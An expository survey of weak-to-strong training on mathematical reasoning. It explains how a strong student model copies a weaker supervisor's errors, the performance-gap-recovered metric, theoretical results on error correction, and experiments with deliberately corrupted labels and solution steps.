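# Copied errors in weak-to-strong training on reasoning tasks, and the filters tried against them

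## How a weaker model trains a stronger one to reason

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable language model (the strong student) learns from answers written by a less capable one (the weak supervisor). On reasoning tasks such as mathematics, these answers are worked solutions. They show the student how to lay out a problem and reach a result, but they also contain the supervisor's mistakes.

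*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) includes a weak model's solution to a problem that asks how many roommates John has if he has five more than twice as many as Bob, who has 10. The weak model ignored the word "twice" and answered 10 + 5 = 15, when the correct answer is 2 × 10 + 5 = 25. A stronger model trained on this solution could learn to write out a calculation before answering, to mark its final answer clearly, and to add 10 and 5, all of which are harmless. It could also learn the harmful habit of ignoring "twice" in a question. Researchers study how much of the harmful part the stronger model learns, and whether such solutions can be removed before training without knowing the correct answer.

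### The standard experiment

Most studies follow the design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023). The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model, continuing its training on questions and correct answers from one task. This model, the weak supervisor, then answers a new set of questions, and its answers, right or wrong, are the weak labels. Next, the researchers fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels. For comparison, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, and its score is the strong ceiling. Unfiltered training, which papers also call naive or full weak fine-tuning, means training the student on every weak label.

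Yang and colleagues applied the design to mathematics. They split the training problems for each of two benchmarks in half, with 7,000 problems per half for one benchmark and 6,000 for the other. The supervisor (Llama2-7b, Gemma-2b or Mistral-7b, with two to seven billion parameters) trained on one half with its reference solutions. The student, Llama2-70b, received only the questions from the other half and the supervisor's responses to them.

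The small model stands in for a person. Burns and colleagues give the example of a future system that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably check for safety or for whether it does what the user wanted. People who train such a system will sometimes reward the wrong thing. When a small model is the supervisor instead, experimenters have the correct answers, so they can count the supervisor's errors and how many of them the student copied. The experiment also runs quickly and needs no human labelling.

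The student may do better than its supervisor because a large pretrained model may already have most of the ability that the task needs, so the supervisor only has to draw it out. "Strong" in this literature therefore refers to capacity, and the student can start with a lower score than its supervisor. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Llama2-70b solved 18% of grade-school word problems before any fine-tuning, even with a prompt to think step by step. The Llama2-7b supervisor solved 34% after its own training. But training the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels can also teach it the errors in them, and Burns and colleagues did measure some copying of errors in their students.

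They also name two ways in which the stand-in is imperfect, both of which could make results look better than they would be with human supervisors. First, human errors may be easier for future models to imitate than a small model's errors are for today's student models, because future models will have been trained on so much human writing. Second, the pretraining text of current models already includes human-level performance on many of the test tasks, and this ability may be easier to draw out than ability no human has demonstrated. The second problem seems especially likely to affect school mathematics, since the web contains many worked solutions.

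### The benchmarks

Three sources of problems recur in the studies of reasoning.

- GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, holds 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, graded from level 1 to level 5, each with a full solution and a final answer in a box that a program can check. Many studies test on a subset of 500.
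- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is one of the competitions behind MATH, where its problems rank as level 5. Researchers use recent papers as a harder test, though a single paper has only 15 questions.

Scores on these benchmarks depend heavily on how recent the model is. The language models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2021 solved between 3% and 7% of MATH. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reported about 81% on the 500-problem subset for a 14-billion-parameter model. A weak supervisor in one study may therefore be far better than the strong student in another.

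### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarise an experiment in one number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the supervisor scores 25, the student scores 40 and the strong ceiling is 70. The student has gained 15 of a possible 45 points, so PGR is about 33%. A PGR of 0% means the student matches its supervisor, and 100% means it matches the model trained on correct answers. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, points out that most results fall in between. PGR can also be negative. When Gemma-2b supervised Llama2-70b on MATH, unfiltered training left the student at 10.0%, below the supervisor's 11.6%, which Yang and colleagues report as a PGR of about −26%.

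PGR can also exceed 100%, because the strong ceiling is only the score of one model after one course of training on one set of reference solutions. Those solutions may suit the student poorly, since Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. A student that goes through an additional stage of training may also outperform a ceiling model that had only one. The effect is not limited to mathematics. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models (models that score responses by how well people would like them), found that students trained with one method beat the reference model by 0.11 points on average when tested on the kind of data they had trained on.

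Some of the values above 100% are partly luck. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters on a filtered set of weak solutions to MATH problems. On the 500-problem test, the supervisor scored 11.4%, the ceiling was 19.6% and the student reached 21.2%, eight problems above the ceiling, for a PGR of 119.5%. On the full test of 5,000 problems, the same student scored just below the ceiling, for a PGR of 98.5%. Other students in the study stayed above 100% on the larger test, the best of them at about 111%, so luck does not explain every value above 100%.

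Performance gap recovered (PGR) is even more sensitive to small changes in the student's score when the supervisor scores close to the ceiling. In one GSM8K experiment by Shi and colleagues, the supervisor scored 74.8% and the ceiling was 80.4%, so each additional point for the student added about 18 percentage points to PGR. Yang and colleagues found the variation in PGR across supervisors so uninformative that they moved PGR to an appendix and reported accuracy in the main text. Comparing PGR between papers also requires care because they don't all use the same ceiling. Yuan and colleagues use a model trained by reinforcement learning as the ceiling, instead of one trained on correct solutions, and call the resulting ratio "reasoning gap recovered".

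### How a solution becomes a training signal

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. The chain and the answer together make up a solution. Chains of thought first became popular as a way of prompting models. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) notes that researchers now also widely use them as training material. Writing out the steps can make a model much more accurate. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model to give the final answer to GSM8K problems directly, it solved 5.2% of them, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out the steps first.

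The usual way to train on solutions is supervised fine-tuning. The student reads the question and predicts the solution one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Yuan and colleagues write out the quantity that training minimises, which for a single solution is

loss = − Σₜ log p(token t | question, tokens 1 to t − 1)

Here p is the probability that the student gives to the token the supervisor wrote. A token with p = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with p = 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula does not take into account whether the solution is correct.

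Suppose that the student, left alone, would start the roommates problem by doubling 10. It then gives a low probability to the supervisor's "10 + 5", so the loss is high at that point and training moves the student towards the supervisor's version. After "10 + 5 =", the student already expects 15, the correct sum, so that token changes little. Training changes the student most where it differs from the supervisor, whether the difference is a mistake or a harmless choice of layout. One solution seldom changes a model's behaviour much. But if the supervisor makes a systematic error, meaning a mistake it repeats, such as skipping "twice" in hundreds of similar questions, the changes all go in the same direction and the student can learn the omission as a pattern.

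Besides fine-tuning the student on weak solutions, a researcher can put a few of them in the prompt as in-context examples. The student then imitates their form on a new question without any change to its parameters. Yang and colleagues used four examples drawn at random from the supervisor's output, so some may have been wrong. The solutions the student writes after seeing those examples can then serve as training data.

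Repeated sampling gives a rough measure of a model's confidence. Language models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different solutions. If eight of ten attempts end in the same answer, the model's self-consistency on that question is 80%. The measure appeals to filter designers because it requires no answer key, but it does not detect an error that the model makes every time.

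Preference optimisation trains on pairs of responses to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. ORPO, a variant, drops the frozen copy and adds the comparison to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. A faulty solution from the weak model can be useful as the rejected response. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the roommates problem, where the rejected response is the supervisor's answer of 15 and the preferred one is a solution by the student that ends in 25. They had no answer key at that stage, so they treated the student's most frequent answer as correct.

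In reinforcement learning on answers, the student writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer matches a label. GRPO, the most common algorithm in these studies, samples a group of solutions to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The student never trains on the supervisor's steps, but a wrong final answer from the supervisor still does damage because the student is then rewarded for reaching that answer. The method also requires the student to find solutions that earn a reward, and Yuan and colleagues observe that many openly available models fail to find them.

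### Why results from classification do not simply carry over

Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets converted into two-way choices, chess puzzles in which the label was the best next move, and reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Each weak label in these tasks is a single answer that is either right or wrong. Newer work often keeps this format. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to improve PGR between two small Qwen models on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for human researchers. Their best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But the mathematics task asked only for a true-or-false verdict on a solution, so the result is little evidence about errors that a student copies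 into its own solutions.

A worked solution, by contrast, is a long text that can be partly right and partly wrong. Its final answer is also open-ended. A guess is right half the time on a balanced two-way question but almost never on the roommates problem. Yang and colleagues point out that the original study's main remedy, an extra term in the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, assumes a fixed set of labels and does not extend naturally to free text. One advantage of open questions is that two models that are both wrong will often give different answers, whereas on a yes-or-no question they necessarily agree. They will still agree on an open question if both overlook the word "twice".

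A right answer can also follow from wrong steps. For example, a solution to the roommates problem that multiplied 5 by 5 would arrive at 25. Final-answer correctness therefore differs from step correctness, which requires every intermediate step to be right, and automatic checking usually covers only the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues noticed such false positives in 2021. In one set of weak GSM8K solutions that Yang and colleagues had selected for training, 90% ended in the right answer, but GPT-4o graded only 73% of a sample as free of errors in the steps.

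The written steps, though flawed, seem to be what makes weak solutions worth learning from. When Shi and colleagues repeated unfiltered training on GSM8K with bare answers in place of worked solutions, the student scored 13.6%, below its supervisor's 14.6%. With worked solutions, it scored 75.2%, slightly above its supervisor's 74.8%. Their explanation is that written steps let the student tell sound parts of a solution from unsound ones, while a bare wrong answer contains nothing else to learn from. The comparison fits that explanation but does not test it directly.

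## What theory says about which errors a student copies

A student that learned its training data perfectly would copy all of its supervisor's errors. To see why, suppose the supervisor answers question x with solution y with probability w(y | x), and the student gives that solution the probability s(y | x). Averaged over many weak solutions to the question, the fine-tuning loss is

average loss = − Σ w(y | x) log s(y | x) = H(w) + KL(w ‖ s)

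where the sum runs over all possible solutions. H(w), the entropy, measures how varied the supervisor's solutions are, and the student cannot change it. KL(w ‖ s), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the supervisor's. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the student reproduces the supervisor's distribution exactly. Such a student is right exactly as often as its supervisor, and its PGR is 0%.

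*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for several supervisors. With unlimited data and no restriction on what the student can represent, the student learns the average of the supervisors' distributions. Its expected score is the average of their scores, so it cannot beat the best of them. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a student that overfits an unlimited supply of weak labels.

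Any improvement from training must therefore come from a gap between real training and this ideal. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the gaps that earlier theories rely on: the student has more capacity than its supervisor, trains with stronger regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler solutions), or stops before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors. Even without such a gap, a student can improve if it chooses its answers differently after training.

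### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the supervisor is right 40% of the time on one kind of question, and the other 60% of its answers are split evenly among 30 wrong values, 2% each. A student that has copied these probabilities and samples from them is also right 40% of the time. If the student always gives its most likely answer instead, it is right every time, because the correct answer has a probability of 40% and each wrong one has only 2%.

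Now suppose the wrong 60% of answers all share one systematic error, such as skipping the word "twice". Sampling still gives the right answer 40% of the time. But the most likely answer is now wrong, so a student that always chooses it falls from 40% accuracy to zero.

A setting called temperature controls how a language model chooses among possible outputs. At temperature 1 the model samples from the probabilities it has learned, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely output. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a supervisor answers at random some of the time and correctly otherwise, a student at a low enough temperature will beat it. They also trained small models on human chess games. A model trained only on players rated up to 1,000 played at a rating of about 1,500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which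 they connect to a lack of diversity in the data.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of independence more directly. It simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but only close to 20% at temperature 1. The paper notes that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote may not help.

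A weak-to-strong experiment usually has one supervisor, which may write only one solution per question, so the student may be unable to average over several solutions to the same question. It can still average over solutions to similar questions. Correct solutions to similar problems contradict a random arithmetic slip, but there are none to contradict an error the supervisor makes in every problem containing the word "twice". The next section describes experiments with deliberately corrupted solutions that measure how much this difference matters.

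When a model writes out a solution at temperature 0, it picks the most likely token at each step. This may not lead to the most likely final answer, because many differently worded solutions can end in the same number. Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer is closer to the vote in the theory.

### How errors add up over several steps

A solution is fully correct only if every step is. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) writes the chance of success as the product of each step's chance of being right, given that the earlier steps were right. If the student copies an error rate of 5% per step and the errors are independent, an eight-step solution is fully correct about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and a two-step solution about 90% of the time. Halving the error rate to 2.5% raises the eight-step figure to about 82%, so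 a filter that removes some of the copied step errors could help most on long problems.

Errors are not independent in practice. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long tasks after giving them the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that they only had to carry out the steps. Models became more likely to make a mistake once their context contained their own earlier mistakes. How this clustering affects the calculation above depends on what the 5% measures. If it is the error rate after correct steps only, 66% of solutions are still fully correct, but the failed ones contain more errors. If it is the average over all steps, the errors are concentrated in fewer solutions, so more than 66% are fully correct.

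A student can also make errors that its supervisor never made, so a wrong step in its solution doesn't prove that it copied the step. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* studies a simplified model that learns to solve linear regression problems by imitating gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate a little at each step. All the training steps are correct, but the student sees only a few per problem and must continue beyond them at test time. With enough training steps in total, it learns the exact procedure and can continue correctly. With too few, it may add a new error at each step and never correct it, so that the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. Or each step may magnify the existing errors, which makes the growth exponential. When each problem comes with few data points, adding training steps can at first make long solutions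 worse.

### When a student corrects its supervisor

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student classifier can correct non-random errors. They treat the weak label as a fixed function of the input, so some examples always get the wrong label. Others get no label because the supervisor abstains. They call it pseudolabel correction when the student makes fewer errors than the weak labels do on examples that have a weak label, and coverage expansion when the student also does well on examples that have none.

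Both effects depend on neighbours, which are examples that should get the same answer, such as paraphrases of a text. Suppose a wrongly labelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, and the student tends to give neighbours the same answer. To reproduce the wrong label, the student would have to get the neighbours wrong too, so it reaches a lower training loss by ignoring that label.

The theorem puts numbers on this for one class of examples at a time. Let α be the share of weak labels in the class that are wrong, D the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the weak label, and R the share on which the student is not robust, meaning that it answers some neighbour differently. Then

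student error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c) + 2αR / (1 − 2α)

The number c measures expansion. If c is 0.8, a large group that makes up half of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours that make up at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. The theorem requires this only of groups that the student could produce by its pattern of right answers. Without any assumption about neighbours, the best available bound is D + α, where α is the supervisor's error, so it can never show an improvement. If the student is fully robust, the new bound falls below α whenever D is less than 1.5cα. The theorem also requires that fewer than half of the weak labels in each class are wrong and that the student fits the weak labels reasonably well. Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for students that are robust only on average.

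They tested the bound on film reviews. The supervisor was a rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model's representation of the text. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the measured expansion was 0.85. A tighter version of the bound put the student's error at no more than 5%, and the worst of five training runs had an error of 4%. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the expansion was only 0.50. The bound was 37%, so it guaranteed no improvement over the rule, and the student's error was 35%, slightly worse than the rule's.

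The student also labelled reviews on which the rule had abstained, with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. This coverage expansion matters for filters because they also leave questions without labels. The student may still learn to answer those questions if the remaining ones are close enough to them, but filters tend to remove the hard questions.

Which errors a student copies also depends on how it represents its inputs. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could reproduce the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and learn nothing else. A student can correct wrong labels only if the examples around them are labelled correctly. If the supervisor mishandles every question that contains "twice", the closest neighbours of a wrong solution are also wrong.

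Neighbours are harder to define in mathematics than in film reviews. A paraphrase of the roommates problem has the same answer, but replacing "twice" with "three times" changes the answer even though almost all the words stay the same. A student that gives the same answer to similar-looking problems would make the same kind of error as the weak model.

### Misfit as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a simpler formula for tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared distance from the truth:

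student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

Misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the weak labels. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 1. Under the theorem's assumptions, the part of the weak labels that the student fails to learn is all error.

The proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point, and the predictions available to the student as a region that contains the truth. The supervisor's predictions may lie outside this region. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor. If the region is convex, the lines from that point to the supervisor and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances,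 which rearranges to the formula.

The result assumes that the loss is squared error and that the student finds the best fit to the weak labels over the whole distribution of questions. It also assumes that the student can represent the true function and that the functions available to it form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also available. The set is convex when only the last, linear layer of a network is trainable. Charikar and colleagues relax the assumptions of perfect representation and unlimited data, which adds error terms, but they do not cover classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) extends the approach to a wider family of losses and bounds the error averaged over data and trained models.

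A student's disagreement with its supervisor, or misfit, can reflect a loss of accuracy as well as a gain. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model supervise the worse one, misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. The formula is therefore useful only if there is already reason to believe that the student can represent the truth better than its supervisor can. In experiments on molecular properties, where this was the case, the gain stayed close to the misfit. On one data set, the student with the lowest supervisor error minus misfit was the best of eight, but measuring the supervisor's error requires correct answers.

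### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, extend the geometric picture to a choice between several supervisors. They split each supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. The student inherits the first part in full and filters out the rest. In the simplest case, where the student finds the closest available fit to the weak labels,

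student error = A + inherited part of the supervisor's error

where A is the error that would remain even with perfect labels. The student beats its supervisor only if the part it filters out is larger than A.

Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce very different students. In an example from Li and Cai, both supervisors have an average squared error of 5, but one student's error is 3 and the other's is 6. This can happen, for instance, if A is 2 and each supervisor's error has components of size 4 and 1. The student's error is 3 if it filters out the large component and 6 if it filters out the small one. In a simulation with several supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did.

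They also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can always settle which supervisor to use. Their example has three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. Supervisor 1 always predicts 2u + z + v and supervisor 2 always predicts −2u + z − v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from supervisor 1 and −2u + z from supervisor 2. The true target is either ½u + v or its negative. The average squared errors follow directly:

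| True target | Supervisor 1 | Student of supervisor 1 | Supervisor 2 | Student of supervisor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| −(½u + v) | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

A researcher without the true answers could not tell the two rows apart, because the questions, both supervisors' predictions, how often they disagree, and the students trained on them are all the same. But supervisor 1 is the better choice in the top row and supervisor 2 in the bottom row, so picking one without further information risks almost doubling the student's error. Mixing their labels reduces this risk. The best mixture gives the better supervisor a weight of 5/8 and lowers the student's error to 2, while an equal mixture, which requires no knowledge of the target, gives 2.25.

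Comparing supervisors reveals only how their errors differ. If they all make the same error, their predictions agree, just as they would if the shared answer were true.

A small number of clean labels, meaning correct answers to some of the questions, can supply the missing information. To choose among m supervisors, a researcher needs to estimate at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is. The expected loss from choosing imperfectly then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of clean labels. In another simulation, Li and Cai counted the clean labels needed to judge whether the student would improve on its training labels in every one of a set of comparisons, with a 10% chance of any mistake across the set. When all the comparisons depended on the same unknown quantity, about 100 labels were enough for anywhere from 2 to 256 comparisons. When the comparisons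 were independent, 2 comparisons required 175 labels and 256 required 749. These figures come from synthetic data, and clean labels drawn at random may miss a rare type of question.

### Asking the strong model to rewrite the labels

Yang and colleagues had the strong model write new solutions after seeing a few weak ones. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) conclude that, within a simplified statistical model, this kind of refinement cannot completely remove the supervisor's errors.

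The analysis assumes that a language model's output is a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as styles or ways of handling a task. The untrained strong model carries out each concept well but uses them in the wrong proportions. The weak supervisor has the right proportions for the task but carries out each concept with some bias. A student trained on weak labels learns the bias along with the proportions, and more data does not remove it. Refinement avoids most of this bias because the strong model writes the new labels itself. However, the strong model has to infer the right concept from flawed examples, and it usually leaves some weight on the wrong ones. The remaining error shrinks quickly when the concepts are easy to tell apart, but it can stay large when the supervisor's bias makes one concept look like another.

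Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that does converge to the right answer. It estimates the concepts from the strong model's output and their proportions from the weak model's output, then matches the two. They acknowledge that it is idealised and may be impractical for tasks such as mathematics. In a small experiment on teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona, training on weak labels made its answers less accurate, while refinement kept them accurate but only partly transferred the persona. A version of the matching procedure kept the answers accurate and transferred the persona.

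This result is compatible with the more optimistic theorems because those concern how the student compares with its supervisor, while Somerstep and colleagues compare it with the truth. A student can correct many of its supervisor's errors and still keep a share of them, no matter how much weak data it receives.

### Why longer training can undo the gain

The theorems so far mostly describe a student after training, but *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes the student during training. The task has two classes and two kinds of clue, easy and hard. Some examples contain only easy clues, some only hard ones, and some both. The supervisor, a linear network, can learn only the easy clues, so it labels examples correctly when they contain one and guesses when they do not. The student, a two-layer network, can learn both kinds. It learns the hard clues from examples that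 contain both, which the supervisor labels correctly by using the easy clues.

Oh and colleagues prove that, given enough data, there is a point early in training at which the student gives the true answer on every training example, including those with wrong labels. They also observed in experiments, but did not prove, that the gain can disappear with further training. Their explanation is that correctly labelled examples contribute little to further changes once the student has learned them, while the wrongly labelled ones still have a high loss. The wrongly labelled examples therefore come to dominate, and the student starts to unlearn the hard clues to fit them.

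In one simulation, 30% of the examples had only hard clues, and the supervisor's accuracy was 85%, which is what guessing on that 30% would produce. With 20,000 weak labels, the student became almost perfect early on and then deteriorated. With 2,000, it fitted every weak label but still beat the supervisor, because it memorised the wrong labels through irrelevant details of each example without losing the useful clues. With 75, it also memorised the labels but ended close to the supervisor. Fitting wrong labels is therefore sometimes harmless, depending partly on the amount of data.

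### Which conclusions apply to written reasoning

None of these proofs covers a large language model that learns from multi-step solutions containing mistakes. Lang and colleagues study classifiers. Charikar and colleagues and Li and Cai study numerical predictions with squared error, and Li and Cai also assume a linear student. The proofs by Somerstep and colleagues cover regression and simplified models of text, and those by Oh and colleagues cover a small network on artificial data. The one analysis of step-by-step training assumes that every step shown to the student is correct.

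The loss argument applies to written solutions, since it treats each complete solution as one possible outcome and assumes nothing about its form. The difference between scattered and shared errors also carries over, at least for final answers.

The limit on unlabelled data does not fully apply in mathematics, because the question determines the answer and a good enough model can work out for itself that John has 25 roommates. But a filter that uses only the models' agreement or confidence relies on shared mistakes being rare, and testing that assumption requires a sample of questions with known answers.

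The numerical bounds do not carry over to reasoning tasks. Misfit, for example, would also count harmless differences in wording between written solutions. The danger of overtraining more plausibly carries over, since fine-tuning on text also gives the largest loss to tokens the student finds unlikely. Burns and colleagues found that early stopping helped on some of their tasks but not all. However, finding the best stopping point requires knowing when true accuracy peaks, which again takes some correct answers.

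## Experiments with deliberately corrupted training data

If students average out scattered errors but copy shared ones, a set of weak labels with scattered errors should produce a different student from an equally accurate set with shared errors. Researchers can check this by corrupting the training data themselves, which lets them control how many errors there are and what the errors have in common. They have done so with single labels, the steps of worked solutions, and the rewards in reinforcement learning.

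### Labels with the same accuracy but different errors

In their 2023 label experiments, Burns and colleagues measured copying by student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two models give the same answer. If the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and agreement is 80%, the student must repeat the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of questions. After unfiltered training, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students had learned some of its errors.

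Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting another model's mistakes when there is little fine-tuning data. To test what happens when the mistakes are easy to fit, they used SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor and student were linear classifiers trained on a language model's internal representation of each question, which is a long list of numbers. The supervisor used only the first part of the list and the student used all of it, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student ended up little better than the supervisor.

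They then started from the correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. The student was much more accurate than these labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student roughly matched that supervisor's original accuracy, which suggests that it had removed the random errors and kept the supervisor's own.

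On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels that were as inaccurate as a real weak model's but had errors on different questions. One set had errors on randomly chosen questions, and others had them on the longest questions, the shortest, those on which the strong ceiling model was least confident, or those it got right most confidently. The students' scores varied widely between sets. With random errors, accuracy often rose throughout training. With a real weak model's errors, students often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. Students overfitted much sooner when the errors fell on the longest questions, which are easy to recognise.

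In reward modelling, when the student and supervisor differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy began to fall well before it had seen the whole training set once. The student was therefore learning the kinds of errors its supervisor tends to make, rather than memorising repeated examples. Stopping training at the best point, which can only be identified with correct answers, would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. A stopping rule that used only held-out weak labels gained about 5 of those 15 points.

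### A loss that lets the student disagree

The study's main remedy was an auxiliary confidence loss, which adds a term for the student's own answer to the usual one for the weak label:

loss = (1 − α) CE(s, w) + α CE(s, ŝ)

Here s is the probability the student gives to "true", w is the probability the supervisor gives to it, and ŝ is s rounded to 0 or 1. The cross-entropy, CE, is lowest when the student's probability equals its target. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

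The formula is equivalent to training on one blended target, (1 − α)w + αŝ. Suppose the supervisor gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student towards 0.9. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, so the student can still answer "false".

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest model supervised the largest student. The student's agreement with the supervisor fell mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong. When the two models were close in size, the loss did slightly worse than unfiltered training. It also failed when Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to the text of every question. Average PGR was then 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and about 5% with the confidence loss.

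The method does not transfer directly to worked solutions because the rounding depends on a short list of possible answers, which free-text solutions don't have. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of the student's answers in each batch rounded to 1, which makes sense when about half of the true labels are 1. They say this balancing is practical only for tasks with few classes. One could apply the loss to each token instead, but once the supervisor has written "10 + 5 =" in the roommates problem, the extra term would only make the student more confident in 15. The student's disagreement would be useful earlier, where the supervisor left out "2 ×", but at that point the student may also disagree about harmless wording. Burns and colleagues tried another loss that multiplies the two models' probabilities and could perhaps be adapted to text, but it performed much worse than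 the main version in early tests.

### Slips that stay local and slips that spread

Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, corrupted the steps of worked arithmetic problems. A program did each calculation by the method taught in school and printed the intermediate values, so the researchers knew every correct step. They then fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small language model, on 20,000 of these calculations per task. The tasks included adding numbers of up to ten digits and finding the median of up to ten numbers.

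They compare two kinds of error. With static noise, the program finishes the calculation correctly and the researchers then change the printed text. With dynamic noise, they change a value during the calculation, and all later steps use the changed value. The sum 47 + 38 shows the difference:

| Step | Correct | Static noise | Dynamic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the units | 7 + 8 = 15 | 7 + 8 = 25 | 7 + 8 = 25 |
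| Write and carry | write 5, carry 1 | write 5, carry 1 | write 5, carry 2 |
| Add the tens | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 |
| Answer | 85 | 85 | 95 |

Without noise, the model solved every addition problem and 97% of the median problems. Static noise did little damage. Addition stayed perfect even when the researchers randomised 70% of the digits in every training example, and failed only at around 90%. Median finding was largely unaffected at 25%. At higher levels its accuracy dropped to about 50%, mostly because the model could no longer average the two middle numbers of even-length lists, though it could still pick out the middle number of odd-length lists.

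The written steps protected the model from the corruption. When it trained on final answers alone, its accuracy at addition fell in proportion to the share of corrupted examples. Deleting about 75% of the lines from every example lowered addition accuracy to 60%, but with all intermediate lines deleted it recovered to 91%, apparently because an inconsistent method was harder to learn from than no method.

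Dynamic noise did far more damage than static noise. When the researchers applied it to every example, intensities above 50% destroyed performance on all tasks. In median finding, the model could no longer reliably learn how or when to divide by two once the intensity passed 30%. Havrilla and Iyer attribute the difference to the model predicting each token from several earlier steps. After a static error, the other steps still indicate the right continuation, but after a dynamic error, every later step is unreliable.

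Static and dynamic noise intensities are not equivalent. Static intensity is the chance of changing each printed digit, while dynamic intensity is the chance of changing each newly computed value. At 30% dynamic intensity, a calculation with ten computed values has a 97% chance of containing at least one changed value (1 − 0.7¹⁰), so the training data contains almost no correct calculations. Dynamic noise can also make the calculations much longer, which may cause some of the damage.

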